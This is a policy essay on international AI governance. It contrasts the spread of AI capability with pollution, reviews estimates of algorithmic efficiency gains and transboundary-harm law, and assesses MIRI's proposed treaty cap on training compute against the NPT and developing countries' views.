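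Members also had little to fear if they missed their targets. A country that did so was supposed to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period, but it could avoid this by refusing a new target or leaving. Canada withdrew in 2012, when it was far above its limit. Barrett doubts that negotiators could have copied the ozone treaty's trade measures. Refrigerators with CFCs were a small and identifiable group of products, whereas almost everything a country exports takes some fossil fuel to make. Cutting fossil-fuel use was also much more expensive than replacing CFCs, so bringing in poorer countries would have required far larger payments.

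## How the spread of AI capability differs from pollution

Supporters of an AI treaty sometimes point to environmental agreements. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, treats the Montreal Protocol as a partial model and credits its success to scientific consensus, available substitutes and economic arrangements that suited poorer countries. The comparison fits AI chips fairly well because they are scarce physical goods, but it fits AI capability, meaning what a model can do, much less well.

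### A product that people want

Unlike a pollutant, AI capability is what customers pay for. Carbon dioxide is an unwanted by-product of generating electricity, and manufacturers could replace the CFCs in refrigerators because families hardly cared which gas was inside. With AI, a bank looking for flaws in its own software needs much the same skill as a criminal trying to break in. Developers come closest to offering a substitute when they remove hacking skills from a model before publishing it, but this also makes the model less useful to defenders.

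No country welcomes pollution from its neighbours, but most governments would welcome a free AI model that works in their languages because their people want to use it. Few would try to stop it at the border. Smuggled CFCs also had willing buyers, but a cylinder could refill only a few car air conditioners, whereas anyone who downloads a model can copy it any number of times.

Pollution reaches people whether or not they want it, whereas an AI model spreads only when somebody chooses to download or use it. That use can still harm others. For example, criminals can use AI to steal records from a hospital that has never adopted it. A country that refuses to adopt a model therefore gives up its benefits and gains little protection from its harms.

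Pollution also tends to fade once people stop producing it. Sunlight destroys a little under 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year, whereas a file does not wear out. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that even an unpublished model is hard to get rid of. Developers save many copies during training, spread over many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another government that every copy is gone. Old models become less dangerous as people repair the flaws these models can exploit, but somebody has to make those repairs in every hospital and bank.

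Outsiders can often measure pollution without permission. Scientists in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan detected illegal CFC-11 emissions from China without entering a factory. A large data centre shows up in satellite images and uses a lot of electricity, so foreign analysts can estimate its size, but they can't see what its chips are computing. Running a trained model is even harder to detect because, by Barnett's account, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. The publication of a model is easy to notice because developers announce it, but by then people have copied the files.

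### Nine countries act and one does not

Suppose ten countries each emit 10 units of a pollutant a year, 100 in total. If nine of them halve their emissions and the tenth changes nothing, the total falls to 9 × 5 + 10 = 55 units. The tenth country unfairly benefits from cuts it did not help make, but the other nine have still cut total emissions by 45%.

Suppose ten countries each have a company that could publish the same powerful model. Nine governments forbid publication and one permits it. The company in the tenth country posts the weights, and within hours people in all ten countries have copies. The nine governments can still punish their own citizens for running the model, but that will deter banks and hospitals more than criminals.

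Chips are like the pollutant in this example, since a chip in one country cannot also be in another. If ten countries each buy 100,000 chips a year and nine of them halve their purchases, the total falls from 1 million to 550,000.

| Countries that act | Units emitted | Chips bought | Countries where people can download the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Five | 75 | 750,000 | 10 |
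| Nine | 55 | 550,000 | 10 |
| Ten | 50 | 500,000 | None |

The last column is too pessimistic in one way, because countries are not equally good at building models. If the only country that permits publication is four months behind the other nine, the ban keeps the strongest models out of circulation for about four months. That delay has some value if defenders use it, but it ends when the tenth country catches up, however strictly the other nine keep to the ban.

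The chip column is too optimistic because the tenth country might buy some of the chips the others gave up, though it can't buy more than the factories make. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips and a few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. He thinks governments could track newly made chips considerably more easily than chips already distributed. Regulators had a similar advantage with CFCs, which came mostly from a few chemical companies. The comparison is imperfect because a chip lasts for years and its owner can rent it to a customer on another continent.

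### Sums, weakest links and best shots

Economists have terms for the difference between these columns. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, including people who did not help provide it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of individual contributions, and he described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount is the smallest individual contribution. For example, if several landowners each build a section of a sea wall, water comes in over the lowest section. Under the best-shot rule, the amount is the largest contribution, as with a vaccine that only one laboratory needs to discover.

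Emission cuts are a summed good, because each country's cuts add to the total, and limits on chips work in roughly the same way. Restraint in publishing dangerous models is a weakest-link good, because the world gets only as much of it as the least restrained capable country provides. Publication is a best-shot good, because everyone can use the best model that anybody releases. A small translation model benefits every country that lacks one, while a model that reliably turns software flaws into working attacks puts every country at risk. Many models bring both benefits and risks, which is one reason governments disagree about them.

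*Transnational Public Goods* (2001), which draws on the economist Todd Sandler's work, explains that states' incentives depend on how their contributions combine. With a summed good, each state is often tempted to leave the work to others. With a weakest-link good, a state that does less also loses its own protection, so equal states have good reason to match each other's efforts. Scott Barrett has used smallpox as an example. One infected country could have reinfected all the others, so rich countries had a reason to help the last few poor ones eradicate the disease.

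States are far from equal in AI, which affects whether they can sustain an agreement. Caparros and Finus (2016) modelled weakest-link agreements and found that unequal states need to cooperate but fail to do so without payments between them. With well-designed payments, even an agreement that includes every state can be stable.

Suppose a release would cost each of ten countries 2 through extra cybercrime, but earn the one publishing it 5 in sales and prestige. That country would gain 3 overall, so it would publish, and the other nine would lose 18 between them. If they instead paid it a total of between 3 and 18 to hold back, everyone would be better off.

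If two of ten countries could publish the model, the other eight must pay both, because either one could release it alone. Each can then demand more by threatening to publish, which would make the deal with the other worthless. The eight would also have to pay again for the next model a few months later. Paying polluters, by contrast, helps even if only some of them agree. If donors pay one of two identical smelters to close and the other refuses, they still cut the smoke by half.

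The ozone treaty gave poorer countries a longer deadline, but doing the same for model releases would be much riskier. A country that kept using CFCs for ten more years slightly increased total emissions, whereas a country allowed to publish dangerous models for ten more years could defeat the purpose of the whole agreement if it had a capable developer. Negotiators could offer later deadlines for chip limits, or to countries with no developers near the frontier, but they would need some other concession for countries like India that may soon have such a developer.

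### Better algorithms and a fixed limit

A tonne of CFC-11 destroys as much ozone today as it did in 1987, so a limit in tonnes still allows the same amount of damage. A fixed limit on compute allows more capable models over time, because developers learn to reach the same capability with fewer operations. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of it comes from better training data.

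*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today, BIS's old threshold for controlling model weights, would then take about 1.2 × 10^24. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, the 757 H100s that a data centre can rent to a Chinese company without a licence would need more than ten years for today's training run but about seven weeks for the later one.

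Hardware is also getting cheaper. The same source estimates that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing as the year before, or nearly 2.9 times as much after four years. Together, the two trends would reduce the cost of a given result about 231-fold over four years, so a training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $430,000.

To hold capability constant, a regulator would therefore have to divide the limit by three every year. By the fourth year, the limit would cover any training run above 1.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fifth of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. About 400 H100s could complete such a run in three months, and they would cost about $14 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. A rule that first applied to a handful of giant companies would by then apply to universities in middle-income countries, even if those universities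 had not changed their plans.

The threefold rate is towards the low end of the estimates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) calculated a higher rate. They first gave each model a single capability score based on its results in 38 benchmarks. They then looked at families of models, each trained by one developer using the same method at different sizes. Within these families, the score rose by an average of 0.168 points each time compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.72).

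Scores at the frontier rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute explained. A developer would have needed about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get the same gain from compute alone. But the researchers had only three suitable model families, all of them Meta's Llama models, and the results ranged from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the Californian research institute where Barnett works, measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing model falls. It estimates a 16-fold to 60-fold reduction each year. A commenter on the post objects that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of this. Their developers had used large amounts of compute to make up for weak methods, so later developers could match them with less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency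 vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates and focuses mainly on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it. His lower figure matters for controls on rented compute, since many customers rent chips to run models.

| Source | Central estimate of yearly gain | Stated range | Central estimate after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 40× |
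| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3× | None | 81× |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 1× to 50× | 1,300× |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10,000× |
| MIRI | 20× | 2× to 200× | 160,000× |

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into large ones over four years, so the last column is a poor basis for planning. Epoch AI's survey found published estimates from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, and Epoch doubts that new algorithms alone explain the high rates. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years apart. A tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, but the two designs are not very different.

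Some evidence also suggests that a cap on compute would itself slow the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some of the most important advances help large training runs far more than small ones. At 10^16 operations, methods may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did. But one H100 can finish a run of that size in under a minute, so the result is weak evidence about a cluster of 400 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the paper implies a gain of about 2.2-fold a year at 10^23 operations, or roughly 25-fold over four years. That figure is extrapolated from much smaller experiments.

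*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. If compute stopped growing, capability would eventually level off, and a cap would work much better than the table suggests. But the paper also offers another explanation, that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their compute was growing. Under a cap, they would have good reason to look for methods that suit small runs.

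Published weights speed up this erosion because developers can distil a large model into a smaller one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A country that could not afford the original training run may therefore be able to afford an imitation, if someone has already released the original or sold access to it.

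Poorer countries do not necessarily catch up as AI capabilities spread. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates an access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets everyone do more with the compute they have. The richest developers also benefit from the performance effect and may reach new capabilities first. In a few years, a Kenyan university could train a model as good as today's best and still be as far behind the frontier as it is now. The access effect matters more to a regulator worried about a particular danger, such as automated hacking.

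### Outsiders, leakage and responsibility

AI resembles pollution more in its politics than in how it physically spreads. In both cases, people suffer from decisions that foreigners made without consulting them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues for international collaboration on this basis, since harm from AI does not stay within one jurisdiction.

Pollution and AI activity can both leak to countries with laxer rules. Economists measure leakage as the increase in other countries divided by the reduction at home. In the ten-country example, nine countries together cut emissions by 45 units. If factories move to the tenth country and emit 9 units there, the leakage rate is 20% and total emissions are 64 units instead of 55. Singapore's pause on new data centres similarly pushed developers, and their demand for power and water, across the border to Johor.

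Rented compute can leak more completely than pollution. If Malaysia refuses to rent 8,000 chips to a Chinese developer and a European company rents it the same number, the leakage rate for that contract is 100%, and Malaysia has lost the income without reducing the developer's access to compute. This is a good reason for the American limit to apply worldwide. Publication leaks most easily, since one developer in one permissive country can make a model available everywhere. Governments can discourage leakage of pollution with a charge on imported goods, as the European Union does for steel and cement. They have no comparable way to charge for a download, although they could ban the sale of services that use a particular model.

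Developing countries can also say, as they do about the climate, that others caused the problem. Companies in the United States and China built nearly all the frontier models, and high-income countries host most of the compute. A Ghanaian hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack has as strong a claim to assistance as a Ghanaian farmer hit by drought.

Poorer countries also demand a larger share of remaining emissions because past emissions used up much of what the atmosphere can safely absorb. This second part of the climate argument applies less well to AI, because past training runs have not used up a comparable resource. They have often made it cheaper for others to develop AI, as when Uganda's Sunbird AI built its language models on Qwen. The argument would apply again if governments agreed to limit chips. A freeze at current levels would let the countries that bought early keep their advantage,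 much as equal percentage cuts in emissions would favour countries that had already industrialised.

### Could the no-harm rule cover a model release?

International law already has a rule about harm that crosses borders. In the early twentieth century, fumes from a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, Canada, damaged crops and trees in the United States. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and required controls on the smelter. *Pandemic as Transboundary Harm* (Miller, 2023) states the principle lawyers took from the case: no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes significant harm in another state.

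The International Court of Justice later confirmed that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states. The Institut de Droit International (2023) notes that the court derives this duty from due diligence, so a government must take reasonable care but does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur. CCDCOE's *Transboundary harm*, a guide for lawyers who work on cyber operations, distinguishes responsibility, which requires a breach of international law, from liability, which can arise from harm even if the activity was lawful.

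Suppose a Chinese company publishes a model with strong hacking skills. A programmer in Brazil removes its refusals, and criminals in a third country use the altered copy to shut down a hospital in Accra. Ghana then brings a claim against China, and could bring the same claim against the United States if the publisher were American.

Ghana could easily show that the release took place under Chinese jurisdiction. China could have stopped it, and the company might have needed a licence under Beijing's draft export controls. A government that reviews releases may expose itself to more blame than one that ignores them, because it can't claim that it didn't know.

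Whether the principle covers this type of harm is a harder question. The closure of a hospital is surely significant harm, but the court's wording concerns the environment. Some lawyers would extend the principle by analogy. Miller applies it to a pandemic, which resembles a model release in that the harmful thing copies itself. Walton's *Duties Owed* applies it to state-sponsored cyberattacks. Ghana's case would need a further step, because no state took part in the attack.

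Ghana's claim would probably fail on causation. At Trail, the wind carried fumes from one smelter into one valley, and even then the tribunal demanded clear and convincing evidence of injury. In the Accra case, the programmer and the criminals each made a free choice after the release. Ghana would have to identify the model, probably from a computer it could not seize, and show that the attack would have failed without it. All eight models that Anthropic tested in June 2026 could write the same piece of attack code, so for a simple attack China could reply that the criminals could have used another model. Ghana's case would be stronger if only one published model had been capable enough. Marques (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace*, discusses related difficulties when states themselves use AI in cyber operations and nobody can easily trace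 how a system reached its result.

Ghana would have the stronger argument on foreseeability. Developers and government institutes test models for hacking skills, and the effects of a new skill can usually be seen in closed models months before an open model has it. A government with test results showing that the model could build working attacks could hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. It did not have to foresee the attack on this particular hospital. The dispute would be about what reasonable care required. A tribunal might ask whether the company tested the model, warned the makers of vulnerable software and waited for them to fix it, as Z.ai partly did before it published GLM-5.3.

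Ghana could get a ruling only if China agreed to arbitration, as Canada did in the Trail case. Even a favourable ruling would help Ghana less than the Trail award helped American farmers. The Trail tribunal could order the smelter to emit less, but no order can retrieve published weights. The no-harm rule would therefore be more useful as a duty to test and warn before release than as a route to compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds compensation and attribution underdeveloped for cross-border AI harm and outlines an international system to provide them. A common fund could in principle pay the hospital without proof of which model the criminals had used, but it would need financing.

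### Defenders and critics of the comparison

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, go furthest in applying environmental law to AI. To address the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, they rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. They argue that this is already a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. On their strict reading, developers would have to understand a product's possible dangers before selling it. They also point out that human rights tribunals already have jurisdiction to hear complaints, which would partly solve the problem of finding a court.

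Precaution also has a weaker reading, which permits regulation without requiring it. In a dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeal body accepted that a government may rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists when it sets health policy. A developing country such as Kenya could use similar reasoning to defend a restriction on a foreign AI product if the exporting country complained.

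Druzin and colleagues discuss critics who object more to precaution than to treaties. McGinnis sees an "overwhelming case against the current regulation of AI for existential risks", arguing that the benefits of AI are certain and the danger is disputed. Castro and McLaughlin warn that precaution would slow innovation, adoption and economic growth. Their warning matters more in countries that have benefited little from AI so far. Druzin and colleagues reply that Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of the precautionary principle, accepts it for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. That is a fair answer for extinction, but it doesn't settle how to treat a model that might help criminals and would certainly help schools.

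Other writers doubt that pollution is the right comparison. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares the dangers of AI with those of nuclear technology, but notes that a model spreads far more cheaply than fissile material once its weights are released. Despite its interest in the ozone treaty, *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of participants and offers more immediate competitive advantages. Precaution can help a government decide when to act on uncertain evidence, but it does not remove these obstacles. If nine governments follow it and a tenth does not, people in all ten countries can still download a model released in the tenth.

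## A proposed treaty cap on training, and the nuclear precedent

A treaty could in principle replace controls that one country imposes on others with a limit that applies to all of them. The most detailed public draft is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. They think superintelligence could well cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify halting for decades. They concede that the political will for an agreement does not exist yet.

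### The limits on training and on chips

Members would ban new training runs above 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it in advance and get written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate ban, with a threshold of 10^23 operations, would cover further training of models that existed before the agreement. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps these figures.

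The cap is far below current practice. Moonshot used nearly six times that much compute to train Kimi K2.5, and BIS's old threshold for controlling model weights was a hundred times the cap. *International Agreements on AI Safety* finds that treaty proposals generally set lower thresholds than existing laws do. In a post explaining its choice, MIRI says it would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody knows what a model can do until it has been trained, or how much compute a dangerous one would need. It also expects that by the time any treaty takes effect, better methods will let developers train more capable models with 10^24 operations.

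Members would also have to register any group of chips with more total computing power or fast memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The limits would be 253,184 TPP, about a forty-seventh of the Remote Access Rule's threshold for rented compute, and 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The largest unregistered group would be nine H200s, seven B200s or four B300s. Nvidia's B200s usually come in servers of eight, so even one of these servers would need registration.

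### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the product of the number of chips, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Scher and colleagues assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second, and achieve 50% of peak speed. The figures in the last column are for 16-bit arithmetic, which is slower, at 40% of peak speed.

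| Limit | Operations | 16 H100s, 8-bit at 50% | 16 H100s, 16-bit at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring begins | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 18 days |
| Ban on further training of older models | 10^23 | 73 days | 6 months |
| Ban on new training | 10^24 | 2 years | 5 years |

A small laboratory could therefore exceed the monitoring threshold in a week or two, but it would need years to reach the level at which training is banned. MIRI thinks a two-year training run would be unprecedented and might attract attention.

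The cap's weak point is a hidden cluster somewhat larger than the 16-chip limit. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but say clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would reach 10^24 operations in under four months. The cap would therefore depend on sales records, informants and inspections as much as on the chip limit.

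### What a developing economy could still do

Most uses the World Bank recommends to developing economies, such as small tools adapted to local conditions, would need no permission. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text. A Ugandan team that adapted a 30-billion-parameter model using a billion tokens of local text would need 1.8 × 10^20 operations, less than 2% of the monitoring threshold. Sixteen H100s could do this in about eight hours.

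| Use | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A hospital runs a downloaded model on one server with eight H200s | Free |
| A university adapts a 30-billion-parameter model with a billion tokens | Free |
| A ministry keeps a second H200 server in the same building as a spare | Registration, because of the combined memory |
| A government runs a public chatbot on 100 servers | Allowed in a monitored data centre |
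| A national laboratory trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | American and Chinese approval, at 3.6 × 10^23 operations |
| A company trains a model on the scale of Kimi K2.5 | Banned |

Thailand's TARA supercomputer, with its 28 old V100s, would stay below the registration limit, but India's public pool of 38,231 chips would exceed it. The training cap would also affect India. A model with 105 billion parameters, the size of Sarvam's largest, would exceed the cap if it used all of its parameters for each token and was trained on more than about 1.6 trillion tokens. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, which lowers the training compute counted toward the cap.

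Registration would burden a university, which would have to report its chips' serial numbers and give 14 days' notice when asking permission to move them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to put their chips in a larger monitored data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues note that cloud customers already work this way, but a university whose internet connection often fails would lose some of the advantage of owning its machines.

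### Inspectors, forbidden research and outsiders

Inspectors would have to check that registered chips were running existing models and not training prohibited ones. The draft allows for cameras, power measurements, repeat runs of declared work and slower connections between chips. A data centre in Lagos with slower connections could still serve a chatbot, but its owner could no longer rent it out for large training runs. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

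Limits on chips would gradually become less effective if methods kept improving, so members would also restrict research. Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited work, which might include methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for general-purpose models, ways to train across scattered sites and designs for more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Model weights already published would stay in use.

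The research restrictions could hurt poorer countries in a way that the training cap does not. A computer scientist in Kenya with 16 chips has more reason to study how to train good models with little compute than one in California with 100,000. The draft could make it illegal to publish a breakthrough in that field.

Non-members would face a presumption of denial when buying AI chips or the equipment to make them. Exports of many ordinary chips to them would also need authorisation, because the draft covers any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, including the main processors of most smartphones. Members could later stop non-members from renting chips or using hosted models. The ozone treaty's trade ban worked on a similar principle, but the draft's controls would affect far more ordinary trade.

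If sanctions and diplomacy failed, members could sabotage or bomb facilities in any country, member or not, where they had credible evidence of work on superintelligence. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could stop countries that had not joined from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pact between the two countries would probably gain only a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere.

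### What other countries would receive

Members could buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. For a buyer in Indonesia or Brazil, that is better than the case-by-case review BIS now applies, although the chips would be subject to inspection. Other proposed benefits include security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, at an early stage, shared resources for countries without their own programmes, but the proposal does not specify how much anyone would receive. Governing council members would fund the coalition's regular budget, but each country would need its own agency to enforce the research rules.

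That council would initially consist of the United States and China, which could amend the treaty by agreeing between themselves. Other members could propose amendments and attend a review conference every three years. They could also request inspections, but the United States or China could veto any inspection, including one of its own data centres. Developing countries have much more power under the Montreal Protocol, where they can block an adjustment that goes to a vote.

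An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), gave ordinary members a larger role. It borrowed principles from nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

### The nuclear bargain

Scher and colleagues based much of their proposed treaty's structure on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which entered into force in 1970 and now has 191 parties. The NPT divides states into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China, which had tested a weapon before 1967, could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith. All other members gave up nuclear weapons.

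In return, Article IV recognises every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and asks members to share equipment and knowledge, with particular regard for developing countries. States without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that they do not divert nuclear material to bombs. The agency now has more than 700 declared facilities to monitor, and it also helps poorer members use radiation in medicine and farming. Nuclear power has spread much less than these uses, and Africa still has only one operating nuclear power station, in South Africa.

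India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Seven exporting countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on conditions for nuclear exports, and in 1992 they decided to supply most non-nuclear states only if those states opened all their nuclear activities to inspection.

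Many developing countries complained that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporters, was privately changing the terms they had accepted under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, after American lobbying, the group exempted India from its rules, which let India buy reactors and fuel even though it had stayed outside the treaty and built weapons. States that had given up weapons decades earlier could reasonably ask what they had gained by doing so. Complaints about the treaty itself are older. In 1998 the Indian politician Jaswant Singh, soon to become foreign minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". None of the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty has disarmed. Four have cut their arsenals since the Cold War, while China has enlarged its own.

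Defenders reply that the treaty slowed the spread of the bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, whereas nine have them today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. The treaty is not the only reason so few countries have the bomb, since some never wanted one and others relied on American protection. But inspections let neighbours such as Argentina and Brazil trust each other's promises, which helped small states as well as large ones.

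The AI proposal is more equal than the NPT in one important respect, because American and Chinese developers would have to obey the same training cap as everyone else. It is weaker on peaceful use. Its preamble mentions preserving access to the benefits of AI, but nothing in it is as strong as the right to peaceful use in Article IV of the NPT. The history of the suppliers' group suggests that even a written right may be of little use unless somebody has a duty to sell. Such a duty matters even more for chips, since one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced processors.

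### What developing countries have said

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in their written submissions, while most other groups put safety first. Rich countries were among these governments, so the result is only indirect evidence of what poorer countries want.

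Their leaders were more explicit at the General Assembly and the Security Council in September. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, collected statements that show real disagreement:

- Pakistan took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".
- Türkiye called for a UN convention on AI.
- Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia".
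- Argentina promised not to regulate in advance.
- India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

None of these governments endorsed a numerical cap on training. India's position would be hard to reconcile with a cap as low as 10^24 operations, while Pakistan's could allow a cap if it came with guaranteed access.

Developing countries agreed more about who should write the rules. The Democratic Republic of Congo's foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries should not just receive standards they had little part in shaping, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). The country's prime minister supported a proposed fund for capacity-building. South Africa wanted Africa to help write the rules, and Bangladesh asked for technology transfer and affordable access, so a council of two superpowers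 would not satisfy any of these countries.

The G77, the main negotiating group of developing countries at the UN, rejected "technological monopolies" in its Havana declaration of 2023. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for UN-centred governance of AI and fairer access to the technology. Neither text proposes a ceiling on training. China belongs to BRICS and usually works with the G77, so these statements come partly from a country with frontier developers.

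### The 2026 calls to pace development

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter to the US government. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that they wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would require, and stresses that they did not ask for a pause. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), leading developers increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but none feels able to slow down alone.

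The request, as quoted in Fortune (2026), includes no promise of money, access to models or a vote for developing countries. That omission is understandable in a short letter about preparing tools, but any system for monitoring chips would have to operate in countries such as Malaysia, whose government would reasonably want a part in designing it. Congo's foreign minister spoke at the same Security Council session where Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments to work together. If companies want her government's support for a slowdown, they will have to say what Congo would get in return.

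### Why a country without a frontier developer might want the cap

Ghana cannot regulate a laboratory in California or Beijing, but an accident or attack involving that laboratory's models could harm people in Accra. If the danger is even close to what MIRI believes, Ghana is fully exposed to it but would own almost none of the companies that profit. An enforceable cap would give Ghanaians protection that no national law can provide.

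Such a country would also lose little at first under the cap. It would have no frontier programme to give up, and its hospitals and schools could keep using existing models. Without the cap, superpowers might use much stronger AI to pull further ahead economically and militarily. Forethought, a research organisation, advises middle powers to demand a slowdown if they see the United States moving towards total dominance, though it considers this only a stopgap and warns that the United States may refuse.

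A less obvious gain is that, for new models at least, the richest company in the world would face the same ceiling as a Kenyan university. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 operations costs around a million dollars. The university could afford that with foreign support, but it has no prospect of matching today's largest runs.

### Why it might fix the present ranking

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the cap. Their owners could keep running and selling these models, but a newcomer could not train one to match them. A country without its own could use those with published weights, but it would depend on foreign companies for the rest, perhaps for decades. This resembles the NPT's division between states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 and those that had not.

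Chip sales between treaty members would have a presumption of approval, but sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consent of both the United States and China. India could therefore be allowed to buy processors but not to build an industry that makes them. The ban on research into more efficient chips would also stop Indian designers from competing with Nvidia on quality.

Leaving the proposed treaty would be harder than leaving the NPT, which requires three months' notice. A member would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its registered chips, and others could still attack it afterwards if they suspected it of building superintelligence. In practice, the threat of force would put more pressure on a country without nuclear weapons than on the two countries that run the council.

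Negotiators could remove some of these objections without raising the cap. They could give developing countries a vote on changes, as the ozone treaty does. They could also pay for inspections and local computing centres, and require owners of older closed models to offer them on fair terms. These measures might satisfy Kenya, which has little prospect of building a frontier model soon, but India would still have to give up an industry that it has the engineers, and perhaps the money, to build.
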